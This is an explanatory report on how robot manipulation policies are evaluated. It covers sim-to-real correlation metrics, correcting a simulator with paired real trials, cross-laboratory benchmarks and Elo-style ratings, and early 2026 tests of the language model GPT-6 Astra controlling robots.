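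$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf 1\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big].$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest real difference in success rate between that policy and any policy it is misranked against, then averages these values across all policies. Zero is a perfect result. The table gives an invented example with four policies and two simulators.

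| Policy | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| C | 55% | 40% | 10% |
| D | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | | 0.025 | 0.175 |

Simulator X swaps the ranking of B and C, which differ by only five points in reality. The worst violation is 0.05 for B, 0.05 for C and zero for the others, so the mean is 0.025. Simulator Y swaps C and D, which differ by 35 points, so its mean is 0.175. Spearman's rank correlation would be 0.8 for both, although a developer who trusted Y would make a much worse choice than one who trusted X.

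The rank violation can also be low for a bad simulator. It cannot exceed 0.05 if all the policies have real success rates within five percentage points of each other. Neither measure shows whether a policy that succeeds 60% of the time in simulation would also succeed 60% of the time in reality.

### How four simulators compare with real robots

SIMPLER showed in 2024 that a simulator can rank manipulation policies well without copying a laboratory exactly. To make scenes that were "realistic enough", Li and colleagues put a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and matched the colours of the objects and the arm to the real ones. Their main comparison covered six policies or checkpoints on three tasks with a Google robot. One checkpoint came from the very start of training, which makes a high correlation between simulated and real results easier to reach, because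 any reasonable simulator will separate a trained policy from a barely trained one.

PolaRiS, the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, replaces the photograph with a 3D copy of the scene. A person films the scene for two to five minutes. Software fits many small coloured discs to the video so that it can draw the scene from any angle. It also extracts solid surfaces for the physics engine. A separate model builds 3D copies of the movable objects from photographs. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total.

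These realistic scenes were not enough to rank policies accurately, so Jain and colleagues also trained each policy briefly on a mixture of its original data and about 350 simulated demonstrations, recorded in 15 other scenes. With this extra training, PolaRiS ranked policies well even in scenes absent from the simulated demonstrations. The team compared four policies in six pairs of real and simulated scenes, with 20 real trials per policy in each pair. Nearly all of these policies scored between 90 and 95% on the older LIBERO benchmark, although some performed well on the real robot and others performed poorly.

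RoboLab-120 offers variety rather than exact copies of real places. It tests policies trained only on real robot data, running each policy ten times in simulation on each of 120 tasks. The RoboLab team ran no new real trials and instead compared its success rates with RoboArena's ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons of policies on real robots.

| Simulator | What the correlation compares | Real evidence | Pearson correlation |
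|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 6 policies or checkpoints, averaged over 3 tasks | New paired trials | 0.92 |
| PolaRiS | 4 policies, averaged over 6 scenes | 480 new trials | 0.90 |
| RoboLab-120 | 4 policies, each scored over 120 tasks | Existing RoboArena ratings | 0.68 |
| X2Real | 8 tasks, all with the same policy | Trials of the same 8 tasks | 0.84 (progress), 0.74 (success) |

SIMPLER's mean maximum rank violation was 0.056, so its ranking mistakes mostly involved policies of similar quality. PolaRiS also did well within each scene, where its lowest correlation was 0.81. RoboLab put the four policies in the same order as RoboArena. Its correlation of 0.68 understates this agreement, because a rating need not rise linearly with a success rate.

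Four policies is a small sample, however. If the simulated scores were random noise, they would correlate with the real scores at 0.9 or above about one time in 20 and rank the policies correctly one time in 24. The six PolaRiS scenes make a chance match less likely, but all six use the same four policies.

X2Real's correlation of 0.84 measures something different from the other three. X Square Robot ran a single policy on eight tasks, so the correlation shows how well the simulator predicts which tasks are hard for that policy. It is not direct evidence that the simulator can distinguish a better policy from a worse one. The correlation for progress was 0.99 on the five easier tasks and fell to 0.84 when the company added the three that need precision. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates its correlation over 16 combinations of method and task, so its result reflects both differences between methods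 and differences between tasks.

### Video models as simulators

A video model trained on robot recordings can replace both the physics engine and the renderer. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) adapts Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 for this purpose. The model takes the current pictures from the robot's four cameras and the arm positions the policy has chosen, and generates the pictures that should follow. The policy responds to the generated pictures with its next movements, and this repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

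This approach needs no 3D models, masses or friction coefficients. To test a new situation, the researchers edit the first picture, for example by adding a toy or changing the background. They checked the results against more than 1,600 real trials of eight checkpoints of one Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks. The simulated trials ranked the checkpoints accurately in familiar conditions, although the predicted success rates were too low. For the best checkpoint, the video model also correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would lower the success rate only a little, a new background more, and an unfamiliar target object the most. Across these changes, predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.86.

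Video models are particularly useful for tests that would be dangerous on a real robot. In one generated scene, the policy responded to "close the laptop" by closing it on a pair of scissors. The researchers then reproduced this behaviour with real props.

Generated videos do not have to obey physics. In one example from Choromanski and colleagues, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Small objects and complicated contact are especially difficult to simulate, and eight-second videos are too short for most housework. Jain and colleagues tried an openly available video model, Ctrl-World, on their own scenes and found that it often produced made-up details when the robot touched an object. Its mean maximum rank violation was 0.22, worse than simulator Y's in the example above. The Veo results are better, but they come from checkpoints of a single policy in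 one laboratory's set-up.

### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

A laboratory does not have to choose between many simulated trials and a few real ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine them. The tester runs $n$ real trials and recreates each of them in simulation with the same object in the same place. Let $Y_i$ be the real score in scene $i$ and $F_i$ the simulated one. The tester also runs a large number of additional simulated trials, with an average score of $\bar F_{\text{sim}}$. The estimate of the real success rate is the simulated average plus the average difference between the paired trials:

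$$\hat\mu=\bar F_{\text{sim}}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-F_i).$$

For example, suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 paired scenes, it succeeds 35 times in reality and 28 times in simulation, a difference of 14 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 74%.

This estimate is right on average even if the simulator is poor. The expected value of the first term is the simulator's true average, and that of the second is the real average minus the simulator's, so the simulator's average cancels out. This requires only that the paired and additional scenes come from the same distribution.

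A poor simulator does make the estimate less precise, though. To see by how much, let the tester give the simulation a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\mu_\lambda=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\bar F_{\text{sim}}-\bar F_{\text{paired}}).$$

Here $\bar Y$ and $\bar F_{\text{paired}}$ are the real and simulated averages over the paired scenes. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. If there are so many additional simulated trials that $\bar F_{\text{sim}}$ has almost no random error, the variance of the estimate is

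$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2-2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_F+\lambda^2\sigma_F^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_F$ are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them from one paired trial to the next. Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives the best weight, $\lambda=\rho\,\sigma_Y/\sigma_F$. With that weight, the variance becomes

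$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\,(1-\rho^2).$$

Real trials alone have a variance of $\sigma_Y^2/n$, so simulation reduces it by the factor $1-\rho^2$. The table converts this into real trials.

| Trial-by-trial correlation, $\rho$ | Remaining variance | Real trials needed to match 100 without simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 91 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 51 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 19 |

These are best cases, because the tester has to estimate the best weight from the same few trials. Badithela and colleagues keep the weight at 1 and use confidence intervals that remain valid for small samples, so their savings are smaller. With a weight of 1 and equal spread in the real and simulated scores, the correction reduces the variance only if $\rho$ is above 0.5.

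$\rho$ can be low even when the correlation across policies is high. Suppose four policies have real success rates of 80, 60, 40 and 20%, and a simulator reproduces all four figures exactly, so the correlation across policies is 1. If, for each policy, success in a simulated scene is unrelated to success in the matching real scene, then $\rho$ is zero, and even a thousand simulated trials would not reduce the number of real trials needed. This is plausible for manipulation, because whether a grasp holds can depend on a few millimetres or on chance.

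Badithela and colleagues found that $\rho$ can depend heavily on which test conditions are included. They took a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate and tested it on about 120 other objects, mostly toy food and kitchen items. The correlation between real and simulated scores for each object was 0.72, and simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by about 25%. They then tested π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, with objects in four starting positions. The correlation was 0.59 and the reduction about 20%. When they left out the most difficult position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the reduction disappeared. The simulation results had correctly shown that one position was harder than the others, but were almost useless for predicting which objects the robot would drop in the other three.

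To raise these correlations, the team used the same random seed in simulation and in the real trials, and averaged each simulated score over 20 slightly different starting positions. A laboratory that pairs single trials without these steps will probably save less.

### Whether old validations apply to new policies

A correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real results depends on both the simulator and the policies that researchers used to check it. If a new policy works differently, the simulator may predict its real performance poorly. This makes simulation less useful for detecting sudden progress, because a sudden advance is likely to come from a policy unlike the earlier ones.

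SIMPLER gives the best evidence that this happens. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five newer vision-language-action models in three simulators and on a real robot. The average correlation between SIMPLER's results and the real results was 0.40, down from 0.92 in the original SIMPLER study, and its mean maximum rank violation rose from 0.056 to 0.128. For the same five models, two newer simulators, REALM and VLA-Arena, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.73 with the real results.

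The new policies may not explain the whole fall. The robot and tasks also differed from those in the original study, and the team ran only five real trials for each combination of policy, task and type of change to the scene. Random error in the real scores lowers any correlation, although it affected all three simulators. SIMPLER's design may also be at fault, because most newer policies use a camera on the robot's wrist. SIMPLER pastes a photograph behind the simulated scene, which works for a fixed camera but cannot change correctly as the wrist moves. This was not a problem for the policies tested in the original 2024 study.

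Physics is the same for every policy, so a simulator that was accurate in every respect could test any of them. But existing simulators are accurate mainly where their designers noticed and fixed problems, and those were the problems that affected the policies of the time.

Language models that control robots directly are a severe test of whether simulation can substitute for real trials. When X Square Robot ran GPT-6 Astra on X2Real, it succeeded in 36% of trials under unfamiliar conditions, compared with 34% for the company's own best trained policy. But the simulation paused while Astra made each decision, which took more than 30 seconds. The delay would make little difference with a real cup sitting on a table, but a real ball would keep rolling. The company did not repeat the test on a real robot, and it had used one vision-language-action model to check X2Real against reality. It also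 notes that RoboDojo, where Astra also did well, has no explicit analysis of how well its simulated and real scores agree.

The simulator's errors could favour either language models or trained policies. Stopping the clock helps a slow language model. Slightly wrong colours and shadows may hurt a trained policy more than a language model that has learned from many kinds of pictures, including drawings and computer graphics. Both effects would make language models look better relative to trained policies in simulation than in real trials. Poor simulation of contact could have the opposite effect if it disrupts the language model's movements more. The existing correlations don't show which effect is largest.

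The usual remedy for a mismatch in appearance, extra training on simulated images, is also harder to apply to language models. PolaRiS relies on this training, and the 2026 comparison found that ten simulated demonstrations per task raised REALM's correlation from 0.79 to 0.88. Twenty demonstrations made the policies fit the simulator too closely and hid some of their real weaknesses. An outside tester usually cannot retrain a commercial language model, and doing so would defeat the purpose of finding out what it can do without robot training.

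The paired correction works for a new kind of policy as long as the tester collects new pairs with that policy. An old correction is unreliable because the simulated success rate may be 14 points too low for one policy and 20 points too high for another. Large advances take few real trials to confirm, even without simulation. By the formula for comparing two policies, detecting a jump in the success rate from 20% to 60% with 80% power takes only about 23 real trials of each policy.

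## Comparing results across different robots and laboratories

Suppose one laboratory reports that its policy puts a cup in the dishwasher in 60% of trials, and another reports 70% for a different policy. Even if both ran hundreds of trials, the second policy may not be better, because success rates also depend on the robot and the test setup. The second laboratory's robot may have had a wider gripper or a better-placed camera, or its tester may have put the cup in easier places. Researchers have tried four main ways to make success rates comparable: sending the same objects to every laboratory, letting everyone use one laboratory's robots over the internet, building identical test stations, and comparing policies head to head wherever a robot is available.

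### What changes with the robot

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang et al., 2026) tested five vision-language-action models on four kinds of robot, including a walking humanoid, the Unitree G1. The table shows what a policy must send to each of the other three and what it receives.

| Robot | Movement command | Camera views |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a low-cost arm | 6 numbers: 5 joints and a gripper | 1 from outside, 1 from the wrist |
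| Franka, a research arm | 8 numbers: 7 joints and a gripper | 2 from outside, 1 from the wrist |
| Bimanual-YAM, a pair of arms | 14 numbers: 6 joints and a gripper per arm | 1 from above, 1 from each wrist |

A model that outputs 14 numbers cannot drive an arm that expects six. Even when the count is right, the numbers may be joint angles or a position for the gripper, and either can be a target or a change from the current state. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (2026), which describes the winning entry in a simulated contest, lists all of these formats as options for entrants controlling the same pair of Franka arms. The contest fixed the rate at 20 commands a second, while π0.5 issued 50 a second on its developers' own robots. A list of targets meant for 50 a second would take two and a half times as long to carry out at 20.

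Hardware also changes how accurate a policy has to be. A gripper that opens wide can hold a mug by its body, while a narrow one has to grasp the handle or the rim. Calibration matters too, since a policy may reach for the wrong spot if its camera has moved slightly.

Developers usually deal with these differences by fine-tuning the policy on recordings from each robot, but then the score also depends on those recordings. To control for this, Nguyen and colleagues gave every policy the same 100 demonstrations of each task. They tested each policy on five tasks per robot, with 25 trials per task. π0.5 completed 78% of trials on the SO-101, 84% on the Franka and 94% on the pair of arms. GR00T N1.7, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, had the highest score on the SO-101, at 82%, but completed only 42% of trials on the Franka and 20% on the pair of arms. The last score is low partly because the testers,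 under a safety rule, stopped its microwave trials after nine attempts and counted the remaining 16 as failures. No policy completed a single trial on the humanoid.

The team measured how well the four rankings, based on progress scores, agreed with each other. It used Kendall's W, which is 1 when the policies rank in the same order on every robot. The result was 0.24. Four unrelated rankings would average 0.25, so the order on one robot did not help predict the order on another. Five policies are too few to prove that rankings never carry over between robots, and each robot had its own tasks, so differences between the robots' bodies may not be the only cause. Still, the result gives no reason to assume that the best policy on a Franka is also the best on a humanoid.

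### Sending the same objects to every laboratory

ManipulationNet (Chen and colleagues) standardizes the objects and lets each team use its own robot. For the peg test, a laboratory receives steel pegs in five shapes and a board with four holes for each shape. The four holes have clearances of 3 mm, 1 mm, 0.1 mm and 0.02 mm, the last of which is less than the width of a human hair. The board is transparent, which makes it hard for cameras to see. In a second test, the robot routes a cable around clips in a pattern that is revealed only after the trial has begun. In a third, it clears household objects from a table. Other tests involve building with blocks and need little dexterity, so a failure is more likely to come from misunderstanding the instructions.

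Much of the design is meant to stop teams from submitting only their best attempts. When a team starts the software, a central server immediately registers the trial, and each team gets a limited number of trials per period. The server sends a one-time code that the team must show to a separate camera, which proves that the video isn't old. At random moments, the server also requests a hash of the current video frame. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if even one byte of the file does. After the trial, the team uploads the video, and the organisers check it against the hashes before scoring it. According to NIST, the US standards agency, whose researchers help judge the results, an AI system now scores the trials and experts double-check the scores.

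The result is a worldwide ranking of complete systems, including the arm, the gripper, the sensors and the software. This is useful to a factory manager who only needs the system as a whole to insert pegs. It is much less useful for comparing policies, because a team with a more precise arm has an advantage at 0.02 mm whatever software it runs. The hashes show that nobody altered the video, but they cannot by themselves show that software, rather than a person out of view, was choosing the movements. *ManipulationNet* reports only preliminary results from methods built for one task each, so they do not show how a general-purpose policy would perform.

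### One laboratory that anyone can use remotely

*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) took the opposite approach and put ten robots of four types online for anyone to use. A developer downloads up to 1,000 demonstrations of each task, fine-tunes a policy and runs it on their own computer. The policy requests timestamped camera images and sends movements to a queue, which the robot carries out in order. The developer does not need a robot or have to hand over the model. The first set of tests has 30 tabletop tasks, including stacking bowls, watering a plant and plugging in a network cable. Each policy gets ten trials per task, and the laboratory publishes the policy's success rate, progress score and videos.

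Testers can still differ within a single laboratory. Yakefu and colleagues saw the measured success rate for the same model, task and objects change from 0% to 100% between runs. To find out why, they gave two tasks to three kinds of tester. The first had recorded the training demonstrations and tried to place objects as they had during recording. The second had only just read the instructions. The third had developed the model and wanted a high score.

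The developers got the best results. They noticed where the robot had succeeded and kept returning the object to those places, in a pattern that looked random. The newcomers got unstable results, partly because they did not know how much to vary the object's position. The laboratory now takes its starting layouts from demonstrations held back from training, and testers reproduce each layout using an image overlay like Toyota's.

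In the first results, π0.5 succeeded in about 43% of trials when the team fine-tuned a separate copy for each task. On the same robots and tasks, it succeeded in about 18% when volunteers trained one copy for each type of robot on roughly 50 demonstrations of every task. A score listed only under "π0.5" could therefore differ by more than a factor of two depending on how the model was trained.

Because the model runs remotely, the laboratory cannot check which model it is testing. A user could enter a "general" policy and secretly switch to a specialist for each task, or have a person control the robot. The organisers rely on users' honesty and encourage them to publish their code. The starting layouts are fixed and come from the same recording sessions as the training data. The team acknowledges that policies could overfit to these layouts, performing better on them than on others, but has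 not seen this happen.

### Identical test stations and simulated tasks

RoboDojo verifies results more strictly. Anyone can test a policy privately over the internet, but developers must release the trained model and code to get a verified place on the leaderboard. The organisers also run each entry on hidden layouts and reject it if its success rate there differs significantly from its rate on the public ones. Developers who keep their models secret can still publish results, but only in a separate, unverified list.

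The real-robot half uses three two-armed robots, the ARX X5, the Piper and the Piper X, with six tasks for each. A frame holds the arms, cameras and lights in fixed positions, and other laboratories can build the same station from published designs. Each policy gets ten trials per task, or 180 in total. Three people independently score every trial without knowing which policy they are watching, and the organisers average their scores. The simulated half has 42 tasks, with at least 50 trials of each. These tasks cover changed surroundings, memory, precision, long sequences of steps, and "open" instructions for tasks that are not in the training data.

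By 3 July 2026, the team had tested 30 policies in simulation and ten on real robots. It also asked expert teleoperators to do the same tasks using the same kinds of robot.

| Test | Best policy | Success rate | Human teleoperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, average of the five groups | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 8.80% | 76.03% |
| Simulation, long sequences | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 14.92% | 74.25% |
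| Simulation, precision | X-VLA | 12.00% | 64.00% |
| Simulation, open instructions | π0.5 | 1.67% | 79.75% |
| Real robots, all 18 tasks | π0.5 | 12.8% | 100% |

The human scores show that the robots were physically capable of the tasks, so the policies' poor results need another explanation. But people with more than 1,000 hours of practice each still failed about a quarter of the simulated trials, so some of the difficulty in simulation may come from the controls, the time limits or the simulated physics. These results predate GPT-6 Astra, which later outranked the trained policies on the simulated tasks.

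On real robots, π0.5 succeeded in 13.3% of trials with the ARX X5, 21.7% with the Piper and 3.3% with the Piper X. The Piper X also had different tasks, so its lower success rate does not establish that it is harder to control. The Piper had to stack bowls and stand bottles upright, while the Piper X had to hang up mugs and take LEGO apart. People scored 100% on every task, so their results do not show which set is harder.

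The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of policy. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, π0.5 also had 100 demonstrations per task, yet it succeeded in 84% of trials on the Franka, compared with 12.8% on RoboDojo. Both figures are correct, but readers would judge the model's abilities very differently depending on which one they saw.

RoboDojo's overall success rates were consistent across repeated runs. The team ran all 180 trials three times for each of three policies, and the standard deviation of the overall success rate was at most 1.3 percentage points. Success rates on single tasks varied much more, by up to 23 points for one that involved putting something in a safe. Every run used the same layouts, so the overall rates may be less consistent on new ones.

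### Comparing two policies at a time

RoboArena lets test conditions vary between laboratories. At launch it covered seven policies and seven universities, which all used the same robot design, a Franka arm on a movable table with a standard gripper and cameras. An evaluator sets up any scene, writes any instruction and requests two policies from a central server, which picks them at random and hides their names. The evaluator runs the first policy, restores the scene and runs the second. The evaluator then gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice in writing.

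Conditions have to match only within each pair of trials, so the light can differ between Seattle and Seoul as long as both policies in a comparison face the same light. Evaluators have an incentive to take part because each comparison they run earns them a credit for one that includes their own policy. As in RoboChallenge, developers run their policies on their own servers, so they can keep the models private.

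The team collected 612 comparisons, each between two policies. After each comparison, the evaluators ran the other five policies on the same task, which brought the total to 4,284 trials. The average progress scores from these trials gave a reference ranking. Rankings based only on the pairwise comparisons matched this reference better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy did. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match.

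However, this check favours RoboArena because the reference ranking came from the same tasks and rooms as the comparisons and included the same trials, while the conventional test used different tasks. The result is good evidence that comparing random pairs of policies can replace running every policy on every task, but weaker evidence that evaluators choose tasks that represent what people want robots to do.

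### From wins to ratings

A ranking needs some way to combine wins against different opponents. The Bradley-Terry model, which *RoboArena* takes as its starting point, gives each policy $i$ a positive strength $s_i$ and assumes that it beats policy $j$ with probability $s_i/(s_i+s_j)$. A policy with three times its opponent's strength should therefore win three comparisons out of four. Ratings put these strengths on a logarithmic scale like the one in chess, $R_i = 400\log_{10}s_i$. Replacing each $s$ with $10^{R/400}$ and dividing the top and bottom by $s_i$ gives

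$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}.$$

Suppose policy A has a rating of 1600 and policy B has 1500. The exponent is −0.25, and $10^{-0.25}$ is about 0.56, so A should win $1/1.56$, or 64%, of their comparisons. If policy C has a rating of 1400, the model predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. In practice, software finds the ratings that make the recorded wins and losses most probable. Only the gaps between ratings matter, so adding 100 points to every rating doesn't change the predictions.

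The same formula shows how uncertain a gap is. If A wins a share $p$ of $n$ comparisons with B, the estimated gap is

$$D=400\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The derivative of $D$ with respect to $p$ is $400/[\ln 10\cdot p(1-p)]$, so a small error in $p$ produces an error in $D$ that is larger by this factor. The standard error of $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Multiplying the two gives

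$$\text{SE}(D)\approx\frac{400}{\ln 10\,\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}},$$

which is about $347/\sqrt n$ points when the policies are nearly equal and $p$ is close to one half.

| Comparisons between two near-equal policies | Standard error of the gap | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 69 points | ±136 points |
| 100 | 35 points | ±68 points |
| 400 | 17 points | ±34 points |
| 1,600 | 9 points | ±17 points |

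If two policies split 100 comparisons evenly, one could still have a true win rate of about 60% against the other. RoboArena's 612 comparisons covered 21 pairs of policies, or about 29 comparisons per pair. Using only those 29, the estimated rating gap between two policies has a standard error of 64 Elo points. Including their results against the other five policies would reduce this to about 34 points if all seven were equally good. The launch data could therefore separate strong policies from weak ones but could not reliably rank policies of similar strength.

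The basic model also does not account for the task. If a task is so hard that both policies fail completely, the evaluator's preference is weak evidence about either of them. *RoboArena* therefore adds a version that sorts comparisons into groups of tasks. It estimates how hard each group is and how well each policy suits it, using only the recorded preferences. This version's ranking was closer to the reference ranking than the basic model's was.

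Nguyen and colleagues also ask evaluators to rate each task's difficulty from 1 to 10 and record whether each policy succeeded. If both policies succeed, that counts as evidence that the task was easy, and if both fail, that it was hard. A record of wins and losses alone would show a tie in either case.

### When evaluators do not finish

In *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, Paxton reports that some teams that volunteered to evaluate policies for RoboArena often left some of their assigned evaluations unfinished. He discusses this as a case of "benchmark hacking". The leaderboard has since added flags for policies with few comparisons, and one policy competing for first place had a low-confidence rating.

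Unfinished evaluations can distort a ranking even if every recorded result is honest. Suppose a team recognises its own policy from the way it moves and abandons half of the comparisons that the policy is losing. A policy that would have won 50 of 100 comparisons would then have 50 wins and 25 losses on record. This 67% win rate would put it 120 points above equally good opponents. Paxton does not describe anyone doing this, but the credit system gives teams a reason to take part even if they do not care about accurate results.

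A low-sample flag warns readers about random error but not about this kind of bias. ManipulationNet's rule of registering every trial at the start would help, because organisers could then see who abandons comparisons and when. Organisers could also pay evaluators. RoboColosseum employs up to 30 full-time operators, which makes it less dependent on volunteers but much more expensive to run.

### Repeatable tests and varied tests

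Standardised tests are better for measuring small changes and finding their causes. If a laboratory moves only the camera, it can attribute a fall in the score to that change. *RoboArena* acknowledges that its design makes such experiments difficult because every evaluator changes many things at once.

A good score on a standardised test may apply only to the test scene. In RoboDojo's simulated tasks, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA had the highest average progress score in the standard scenes, 22 out of 100, but it fell to 1.6 when the objects, backgrounds, lighting and clutter were changed. Another policy, Spatial Forcing, fell from 21 to 7 and took first place, so a laboratory that tested only the standard scenes would have chosen a worse policy for varied ones.

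Fixed tests are also easier to overfit. The contest in *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* used the same 50 published starting positions per task for every team. This makes the entries easy to compare, but it lets a team tune its policy to those exact positions. Keeping layouts hidden reduces this problem. Varied tests are harder to overfit because nobody knows which room or object will come next.

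Varied tests need far more data. Nguyen and colleagues ran 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, parks and factories. They split the sites at random into two halves and ranked the policies separately in each. On the Franka and the pair of arms, about 85% of policy pairs came out in the same order in both halves. On the SO-101, only 59% did, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

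The team also estimated how many comparisons a stable ranking needs. Rankings from random samples of about 1,100 comparisons agreed with the full ranking on 90% of pairs, while 95% agreement took about 4,800. The 4,800 figure is probably too low, because a sample of that size contains more than four-fifths of the full data and is bound to resemble it. Choosing the most uncertain pair for each new comparison, instead of a random one, cut the number needed for 90% agreement to between 400 and 500.

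The two approaches can also rank policies differently. RoboColosseum has a standardised track, which uses the fine-tuned policies described above, and an open track, in which evaluators choose the tasks and the policies get no task-specific training. On the Franka, π0.5 came last of the five trained policies in the open track and first in the standardised one. The rank correlation between the tracks was −0.40 on the Franka, −0.20 on the SO-101 and 0.20 on the pair of arms. These figures are very uncertain because there were only five policies, and the two tracks used different tasks and model versions. Even so, the results are a good reason to treat learning a new task quickly and working in an unfamiliar place as separate abilities that each need their own test.

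Varied testing is better for choosing a general-purpose policy, and standardised testing is better for following one skill over time. A head-to-head rating cannot track progress on a skill, because the gaps between policies would stay the same if they all improved by the same amount. It also does not measure whether even the best policy is good enough to use. In RoboColosseum's open track, MolmoAct2 was the strongest of the five trained policies in all six categories of task, with an expected score of 58% to 77% against an average opponent, but it completed between 6% and 13% of its trials in each category.

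## Language models that control robots: the jump of autumn 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model. Within a month, it outranked the trained policies on RoboDojo's simulated tasks. This was an unplanned test of how well the field measures robot capabilities. The advance was large and came from outside robotics, and most of the evidence has a known date, so readers can check which measurements detected the advance, when, and how accurately.

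### From the launch to the first tests

OpenAI's announcement post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists about 40 test results, none of which involves a robot. The closest is BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, on which Astra scored 95.9% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.3%. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to explore and solve unfamiliar environments, the score rose from 7.8% to 99.9%. Williams (2026) writes in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that OpenAI also showed 3D models Astra had made of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission. He thinks this improvement in spatial reasoning led people to try the model on robots.

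The public record does not show who noticed the jump first. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, collects early posts from the social network X, and the ID numbers in their links encode when each was posted. On 7 September, Lingxiao Guo showed Astra turning recordings of a real robot into a working simulation of the same scene. On 8 September, Thijs Simonian posted a video of Astra painting the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm that cost about $150. Astra needed five attempts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reposted the video, and it spread widely. A day later, Wenli Xiao of Carnegie Mellon University showed Astra a recording of a person doing a new task, and Astra repeated the task with a robot arm on the first try.

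Simonian works on robotics at OpenAI, so people inside the company may have known about the ability before the public did. Zhang and colleagues also say that Robocurve's report on its tests of Astra on robot arms came out with the model. They date the report only to September, so it is unclear whether Robocurve had early access.

Robocurve's numbers were more informative than the videos. Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The 95% confidence intervals were 75% to almost 100% for the block and 1% to 32% for the puzzle piece. Even this small test showed that Astra could place objects much more reliably than fit them together, and larger tests later showed the same pattern.

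### The first full benchmark

Zhang and colleagues then ran Astra on all 42 of RoboDojo's simulated tasks, with 50 trials each. Before each trial, Astra received a written description of the task and of the stages that earn partial credit, but no sequence of movements to follow. After each movement, the software reported how far each hand was from its target. Astra had no depth measurements, no object coordinates and no ready-made command for picking something up. It could reread all its earlier notes, but saw only the images from the two most recent turns.

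Astra succeeded in 472 of 2,100 trials. The table compares it with DM0.5, the best of the 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard on 10 September, and with an older OpenAI model that used the same interface as Astra.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.50% | 10.95% | 0% |
| Open instructions | 31.00% | 2.08% | 2.75% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% | 1.67% |
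| Long sequences | 8.25% | 19.50% | 0% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% | 0% |
| Average of the five | 22.48% | 19.34% | 0.88% |

A third language model, DeepSeek-Flash, averaged 1.92% over 420 trials. All three models used the same interface, so that cannot explain why Astra did so much better than the other two.

Astra's lead over DM0.5 depends on RoboDojo giving its five task types equal weight. Without the open-instruction tasks, DM0.5 would have averaged 23.7% and Astra 20.4%. The overall ranking therefore shows little about which model would do better on a given job.

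Results for single tasks differ even more. Astra arranged numbered objects to form the largest possible number in 60% of trials, compared with at most 4.7% for any robot policy. It built a tower in only 2% of trials, compared with 78.7% for the best robot policy, and in one trial it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next. In a mahjong task, Astra could pick out the tile that matched its opponent's play but never completed the task, which the best robot policy did in 90% of trials.

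The comparison was uneven because each side had information the other lacked. Developers had trained the robot policies on demonstrations of the tasks, and Astra got the written descriptions. Zhang and colleagues also cannot rule out that Astra's training data included material about the benchmark.

The team tested whether Astra could adjust when something went wrong, using eight layouts it had already solved. It succeeded in all eight when the camera images were upside down and in six when they were mirrored. When the software moved every target by a random distance averaging 10 cm, it succeeded in three. During one trial with reversed coordinates, Astra noted that it had confused forwards with backwards, then changed its movements and picked up the scissors. With only eight trials per condition, these figures are rough, and the team did not run the same test on any robot policy.

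The team also began RoboDojo's real-robot tests but stopped because Astra's movements had damaged equipment. In the 33 trials that the team kept, Astra succeeded once, at stacking bowls. These trials are a selected sample, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate. For a while, Astra therefore had no valid score on RoboDojo's real-robot tests, although it ranked first in the benchmark's simulated tests.

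### Why the robot policies had also improved

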